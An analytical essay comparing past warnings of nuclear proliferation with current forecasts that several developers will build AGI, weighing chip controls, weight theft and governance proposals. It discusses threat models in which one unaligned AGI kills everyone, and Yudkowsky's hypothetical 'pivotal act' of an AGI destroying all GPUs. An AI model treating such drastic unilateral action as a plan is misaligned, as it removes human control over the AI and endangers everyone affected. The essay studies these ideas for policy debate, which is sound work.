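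Much of his evidence comes from officials' statements. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against waiting for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, called weapons of mass destruction the "core reason" for the war. Karl Rove, one of President George W. Bush's closest political advisers, said in 2008 that without the belief in such weapons, the administration would probably have looked for other ways to constrain Saddam Hussein.

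Hymans explains why the fear was so strong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger secret nuclear program than anyone had expected, and American officials worried that next time they would be too late. But the program had been going badly. In nearly a decade, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars on it without producing any highly enriched uranium. Officials were right that Saddam wanted a bomb but greatly overestimated how close he had come to getting one.

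In the same volume, Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects the view that the United States invaded Iraq to prevent proliferation. The officials' statements don't settle the matter, because a government can use an argument to win support for a war it wants for other reasons. Rove's remark is better evidence for Mueller's view, though Rove had an interest in defending the decision. Even if the government cited the weapons mainly to win support, the fear of them mattered, because winning that support would have been much harder without it. Mueller quotes Francis Fukuyama's view that a request to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on bringing democracy to Iraq would have been "laughed out of court".

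Rice and Wolfowitz, however, were warning about one ruler, not predicting twenty nuclear-armed states. Iraq is therefore good evidence of the harm a false alarm about one country can do, but weaker evidence against forecasts like Kennedy's.

Sokolski concedes that the spread of nuclear weapons might turn out to be harmless, but thinks we should try to prevent it because we would regret it so much if it weren't. Whether this is convincing depends on how much harm prevention does. Another contributor, Seth Carus, cites estimates that a nuclear attack on Bombay would kill between 150,000 and 850,000 people. To save more lives than it took, a preventive war that killed 100,000 people would have to reduce the chance of such an attack by at least 12 percentage points using the higher estimate, or 67 using the lower one. If the danger were a nuclear exchange that would kill ten million, a reduction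 of just over one point would be enough.

Inspections kill almost nobody, so they are worth having even if the danger is remote. Hymans accepts that the United States is right to be vigilant. Mueller objects that even peaceful precautions do harm, because restrictions on nuclear fuel and technology make nuclear power more expensive, which makes it harder to limit global warming. That harm is real, but much smaller than the harm done by invading a country.

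A case where the suspicion was correct is harder to judge. In 1994 the Clinton administration moved toward sanctions and a military buildup against North Korea, after American intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that the country had the makings of a small bomb. The agencies later thought they might have overstated that judgment. The Pentagon estimated that a full-scale war could kill a million people. North Korea did eventually build nuclear weapons, so the warning was correct about its ambitions, but that would not have made such a war worth fighting.

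Anyone who warns about a particular country should say in advance what inspectors ought to find if the warning is correct. A search that found nothing would then count against the warning instead of suggesting that the weapons were well hidden.

### Warnings that make the bomb more attractive

Using force against a suspected program can strengthen a government's wish for a bomb. Hymans thinks the half-built Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was not a genuine proliferation threat, and that the attack prompted Saddam's secret weapons program. Mueller cites research that Saddam sped up his nuclear work 25-fold afterward and dispersed it to make it harder to hit. Mueller also suspects that North Korea learned from the invasion of Iraq that only nuclear weapons would deter the United States. But North Korea had already worried American officials for at least a decade, so the invasion can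 at most have strengthened its resolve.

Talk alone could have a similar effect. A government willing to go without a bomb as long as its rivals did too might change its mind after hearing that they were all about to build one. There is little direct evidence that this happened in the 1960s. Prime Minister Satō's interest in a Japanese bomb in late 1964 was a response to China's bomb, which China had already tested. The intelligence estimates and the Gilpatric report were secret, so foreign governments could not react to them, though they could react to Kennedy's press conference.

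The better-documented examples come from inside the American government. Burr and Richelson relate that when Rusk rejected George McGhee's idea of encouraging an Indian test, he warned that helping another country get the bomb would lead down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". Yet by 1964, according to Gavin, Rusk was among those who suggested that if the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, the United States might as well arm its friends. Such fatalism could have led the government to cause the proliferation it feared.

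Warnings may also increase the bomb's prestige. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation noticed that many people saw nuclear weapons as the mark of a world leader. It advised the government to avoid giving "an exaggerated impression of their importance and utility" and to stress conventional forces instead. It was even wary of promoting nuclear explosives for civilian work, because that might make them seem desirable. But the committee also argued that every new arsenal would weaken the United States, which could have given a government that wanted more leverage over Washington a reason to build a bomb. Johnson's insistence on secrecy at least kept that argument from a wider audience.

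South Africa provides some direct evidence that visible alarm can make a bomb more useful. Sokolski's collection includes a South African official's explanation that his country could not use nuclear weapons in battle, which would be suicidal, but could threaten to use them to make Western governments intervene. He and his colleagues thought this might work partly because Israel had allegedly obtained American arms this way during the 1973 war. This is one official's account, and it concerns the fear that someone will use a bomb, not the fear that many countries will build one.

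The bomb's prestige also has limits. West Germany and Japan became influential without one, although Charles de Gaulle said in 1965 that a country without the bomb could not properly consider itself independent. Mueller doubts that Japan would get much more attention if it had nuclear weapons.

American officials tried to make China's bomb seem less impressive. In September 1962 Rusk approved a propaganda campaign that portrayed the Chinese program as behind schedule, hoping people would greet the first test with "What took you so long?" Most governments reacted calmly when the test came two years later, although nobody knows how much the campaign contributed.

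Giving the public the reassuring facts along with the alarming ones would also help. If Kennedy had mentioned in 1963 how few of the countries he counted seemed to want a bomb, a hesitant government would have had less reason to think its neighbors were about to arm.

### When the cascade does not come

In 2004, as Mueller recalls in Sokolski's collection, the political scientist Graham Allison predicted that South Korea and Japan would respond to a North Korean bomb by building their own before 2010. North Korea tested its first device in 2006, but twenty years later neither South Korea nor Japan has nuclear weapons. Hymans lists other shocks that did not start a general rush for the bomb, including India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, and the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. He also mentions that Israeli intelligence, by its own description, tended to "cry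 wolf" about Iran, and in 2013 it was again pushing back its estimate of the earliest date Iran could have a bomb.

Failures like these should make people less willing to believe the next warning. Suppose listeners think a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If nobody intervenes, the cascades that a reliable forecaster predicts happen 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an unreliable one. After three warnings and no cascades, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50 percent to about 8 percent. If listeners know that governments prevent half of the cascades, it falls only to about 29 percent. Even a forecaster whose warnings work can therefore lose most of the public's trust.

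This is harder to show with proliferation. Sokolski writes that the alarm of the mid-1960s had almost disappeared by 2016, but people may have relaxed because nuclear weapons were spreading slowly, not because they had stopped trusting the experts. The clearest loss of trust followed the invasion of Iraq. Lavoy wrote in January 2004 that the failure to find the expected weapons had made the American public and many foreign governments deeply suspicious of Bush's motives for the war, and had raised doubts about the quality and objectivity of American intelligence.

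Forecasters can protect their credibility by giving odds and a date, stating which policies they assume, and publishing how the forecast turned out when the date arrives. Miller could score most of the agencies' old estimates because the agencies had said more than that something "could" or "might" happen. In 2025 the Belfer Center task force gave a number and a period but no odds, so its forecast will still be hard to judge in 2035.

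## What does the case show about warnings that many actors will soon build AGI?

Some AI researchers now make a forecast that resembles Kennedy's. They expect that once one developer has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), several others will follow within months or a few years. AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave a well-known version of this warning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks developers can't simply agree not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He predicts that two years after the leading developer has "the capability to destroy the world", five others will have it too. If all the big developers hold back, he expects weaker ones to reach that capability later, unless progress in both chips and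 software stops everywhere.

Yudkowsky combines this with a claim about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want, or at least not kill them. He thinks an unaligned system above some level of intelligence would kill everyone, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try" and can't learn from a failure. In his view, building only weak, safe systems doesn't solve the problem, because a less cautious company will build a strong one some months later. He concludes that the first developer must use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops all the others. His example is destroying every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. He doesn't advocate this, and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

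The case for a pivotal act depends on the forecast that AGI will spread. If nobody else could build AGI for thirty years, the leading developer could stop and work on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has solved alignment but each of five followers independently has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the forecaster has overestimated the spread about as badly as Kennedy did, and there are only two followers, the chance is still 75 percent, so an error of that size would not refute Yudkowsky's argument. Making the followers safer would reduce the risk more. If the leader shared an alignment method that was easy to adopt and cut each follower's risk to 5 percent, the total risk from five followers would be about 23 percent.

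Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, uses the small number of nuclear-armed states to argue that powerful technologies don't always spread, and concludes that "the possible is not inevitable". Others reply that AI is much harder to contain than uranium.

### Do the builders want it?

Most of Kennedy's error came from counting governments that could build a bomb but didn't want one. AI forecasters are less likely to make this mistake, because the companies that could build AGI are mostly trying to. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centers exceeds $400 billion. AI companies also have a commercial motive that governments building bombs lacked, because a better model brings in customers. Denis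 Healey's remark that nobody able to build the bomb had resisted doing so describes AI companies fairly well, though it was a poor guide to what governments would do.

The spread of models like GPT-4 is also a rough test of Yudkowsky's timing. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the best language model, in March 2023. Within two years, five other companies had models about as good: Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek, which faced American limits on the chips it could buy. Meta and DeepSeek had also let anyone download theirs. This pace matches what he predicted for AGI, though GPT-4 was not dangerous enough for anyone to try very hard to stop the other companies.

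With AGI, the leader could pull further ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and conclude that AI's own contribution speeds up the research by a factor of 1.7. With that speedup, a leader that starts six months ahead of a rival working at the old pace would be about fourteen months of ordinary progress ahead after a year. But the rival could also use AI to speed up its research, or steal the leader's work.

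Nuclear forecasters also made the opposite error, underestimating how quickly a determined government could build a bomb. In 1949, Robichaud recounts, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one within months. The agencies later made the same mistake with Israel. Since most leading AI developers are determined, this error is probably more relevant to AI than overcounting.

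Demand for AGI could still fall. A country or company that can rent a good AI system has less reason to build its own, just as Japan had less reason to build a bomb under American protection. Governments weaken this effect when they restrict access to AI systems. Developers may also become frightened of what they are building, as some say they already are.

### Uranium, chips and copies

The table compares the two technologies. The entries for AGI describe what its builders would need and do if they use roughly today's methods.

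| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, along with data and expertise |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy a trained model |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Electricity, from related technology | Very large, from the same systems |
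| Visibility | Large plants, and usually a test | Large data centers, but perhaps no clear sign of success |
| Time in the forecast | Twelve years, from 1963 to 1975 | One to three years in many forecasts |
| Latecomers | Six since March 1963, and no nuclear war | One could be fatal, if Yudkowsky is right |

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 article in the magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and think better algorithms may make the best chips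 less important.

Horowitz and Kahn somewhat exaggerate the contrast between nuclear weapons and AI. Natural uranium is not very rare, and bomb material was scarce because enrichment was difficult. Enrichment plants and chip factories are both huge, specialized and hard to copy. The original nuclear suppliers' club had seven member governments in 1975, and the firms that control the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The nuclear suppliers couldn't keep their advantage forever either, as Pakistan's centrifuges showed, and in 1974 American officials hoped only for a delay of ten to fifteen years. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay other countries, but object to the idea that controls could lock them out for good.

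A more serious difference is that an AGI would be easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but Pakistan still had to build the machines and run them for years. Someone who stole an AGI's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run.

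It is also hard to say how many chips are too many. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that "fissile material is not compute" (computing power). Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep its rule of thumb of 8 kilograms for decades. The amount of compute that makes a model dangerous depends on the model's design, data and training. If better algorithms halved that amount every year, a limit that was sensible at first would be eight times too high after three years.

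Panda also doubts that everyone will know when AGI has arrived. The world learned of the atomic bomb when the United States bombed Hiroshima. But when American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, analysts argued about what the traces meant, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A company could train an AGI without producing a comparable trace. Robichaud is right that large groups of servers are easy to locate, but he concedes that it's hard to tell from outside what they are doing.

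### How good would AI non-proliferation have to be?

Since Kennedy's press conference, six more countries have built nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is a great success by the standards of 1963, but it is more than the five additional actors Yudkowsky warned of. If he is right that a single unaligned AGI would kill everyone, governments could limit the spread of AI as well as they limited the spread of nuclear weapons and still fail to prevent that outcome.

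Delay would help only if it lasted long enough. In a 2023 Time article quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Five of the six new nuclear states built their first device within thirty years of Kennedy's warning.

The same record looks much better on the less extreme view that an unsafe AGI would do great but survivable damage. Holding the number of builders to five instead of twenty would then be well worth the effort. The nuclear case can't show which view is right, since no country's bomb ever threatened to kill everyone just because it was badly designed.

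The closest nuclear precedent for a pivotal act is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy, a plan Robichaud thinks had little chance of success, and never used its lead to stop the Soviet program by force. In 1964, when it had thousands of warheads, it also decided against attacking China's nuclear sites. An AGI might give its owner options that no president had, but the owner's rivals would have strong reason to expect an attack, and so to speed up their own programs or strike first.

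### Four proposals

Robichaud draws three lessons for AI: weak rules can become stronger; regulators should look for a choke point, which for AI is probably compute; and norms matter, because most countries that could build a bomb chose not to. The first lesson is the hardest to apply, because the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strict and did so after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret program. With AGI there may not be three decades, and the first shock may be too large for stricter rules to help afterward. Robichaud notes that the norm against nuclear weapons also grew out of a shock, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

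Horowitz and Kahn would drop the nuclear model because they see AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. They recommend technical standards and existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which makes sense for the AI systems that banks and hospitals use. They also argue that a bomb changes a country's position immediately, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. They call superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, an unproven concept, but allow that it might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage. If that happened, their observation that AI is hard to contain would support Yudkowsky's forecast, and product standards would be a weak response.

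The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting were also skeptical that governments could create an AI version of the non-proliferation regime. They pointed out that private companies lead the research, so Washington can't control it as it controlled the Manhattan Project. They preferred to start with voluntary commitments, limits on especially dangerous uses and regular talks among experts. Panda adds that the NPT was a bargain and thinks a similar deal between AI's haves and have-nots would be hard to find. Access to AI is the obvious substitute for the civilian nuclear technology offered under the NPT, but unlike a power reactor, a general AI system is useful for nearly any purpose, including research on more powerful AI.

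*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes non-proliferation for AI. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They don't expect export rules to stop China. They think the great powers will deter one another from seizing a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, with cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centers. Relying on deterrence is more realistic than expecting everyone to accept one developer's pivotal act. But it requires each side to notice the other's progress in time and judge it correctly, and in 1963 American planners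 misidentified the plant that would supply China's first bomb.

Under all of these proposals, someone still builds advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. A ban that applied to everyone would avoid the NPT's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. But in the 1960s the superpowers mostly agreed to restrict other countries, while this ban would first restrict whoever is ahead in AI.

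### The response so far

In December 2026, the best models that anyone can download, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Companies are still releasing more of these models, and Amazon released its first on 1 December, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. Even if the leading developers protect their own weights perfectly, they will delay other actors by only those months unless the companies that publish their models stop doing so.

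The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, mainly because the two countries are rivals, and would probably have done so without any forecast about AGI. At home it relies largely on the companies to regulate themselves. In September, President Trump met technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

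Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, at a meeting President Macron hosted in Paris. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

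The signatories promise to develop common methods for testing advanced models, share warnings about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. But the Paris text sets no shared limit on risk and barely addresses who may build what. In the NPT, the nuclear states promised not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". A company that publishes its model's weights makes them available to everyone. The signatories acknowledge the danger that users will strip out a model's safeguards, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open publication.

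Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In September he had warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to negotiate the framework. The NPT opened for signature four and a half years after Johnson proposed a non-proliferation agreement in Geneva, and at that speed an AI framework would be ready in the spring of 2031.

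### Another forecast with "unless" in it

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress than that. Lifland and colleagues think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

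Their forecast for 2027, like Kennedy's, is conditional. It assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they want one, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause happens and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, they can say that people heeded the warning, while critics can say that the forecast was wrong.

The AGI forecasters have made it easier than Kennedy did to judge whether a forecast was wrong or the warning prevented what it predicted. They give dates, definitions and some odds, and anyone can check them within about a year. The weak point is the word "substantial" in their condition. AI Forecast Ledger lists a report that Anthropic has put off training its next model and set a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace, without giving details. The forecasters could say now whether a delay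 like Anthropic's would count and, if so, how many months it would move their dates. Otherwise their condition will be as vague as the Gilpatric Committee's.

Their forecasts have also moved quickly. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their expected date for automated software engineering by about a year and a half. Less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. McNamara's estimate moved just as sharply in the second half of 1962, but downward. The AI forecasters have lately been surprised by how fast the technology is moving, which makes it harder to dismiss them as habitual alarmists but also means their models have not been very reliable.

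However, they mainly predict when AGI will arrive. They say less about how many developers will have it two years later, and the argument for a pivotal act depends on that forecast.

### Which links exist?

A warning prevents what it predicts only if powerful people hear it, believe it and change policy, and the policy stops builders who would otherwise have gone ahead. Powerful people have heard the warnings about AI. At the UN General Assembly this year, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Their concerns ranged well beyond AGI, though, and it isn't clear how many leaders expect several developers to build it soon. Some executives evidently believe at least part of the warning, since they are asking for a slowdown in their own business.

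Policy has changed much less. Governments have a declaration that sets no limits, an appeal for a framework, and chip controls that they adopted largely for other reasons. There is little sign that these measures have stopped any developer from trying to build AGI. The closest example is Anthropic's delay, which was voluntary. If a rival uses the time to catch up, the delay will have changed which company builds AGI first, and perhaps how carefully, but not how many companies build it.

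The last step in the argument, that the builders would otherwise have gone ahead, was the weakest in the nuclear case but is probably the strongest for AI. AI companies have announced plans to build AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. If only one or two developers have AGI several years after the first succeeds, it is unlikely to be because the others weren't interested. It is more likely that they were prevented from building it, unless AGI turns out to be much harder to copy than GPT-4 was.
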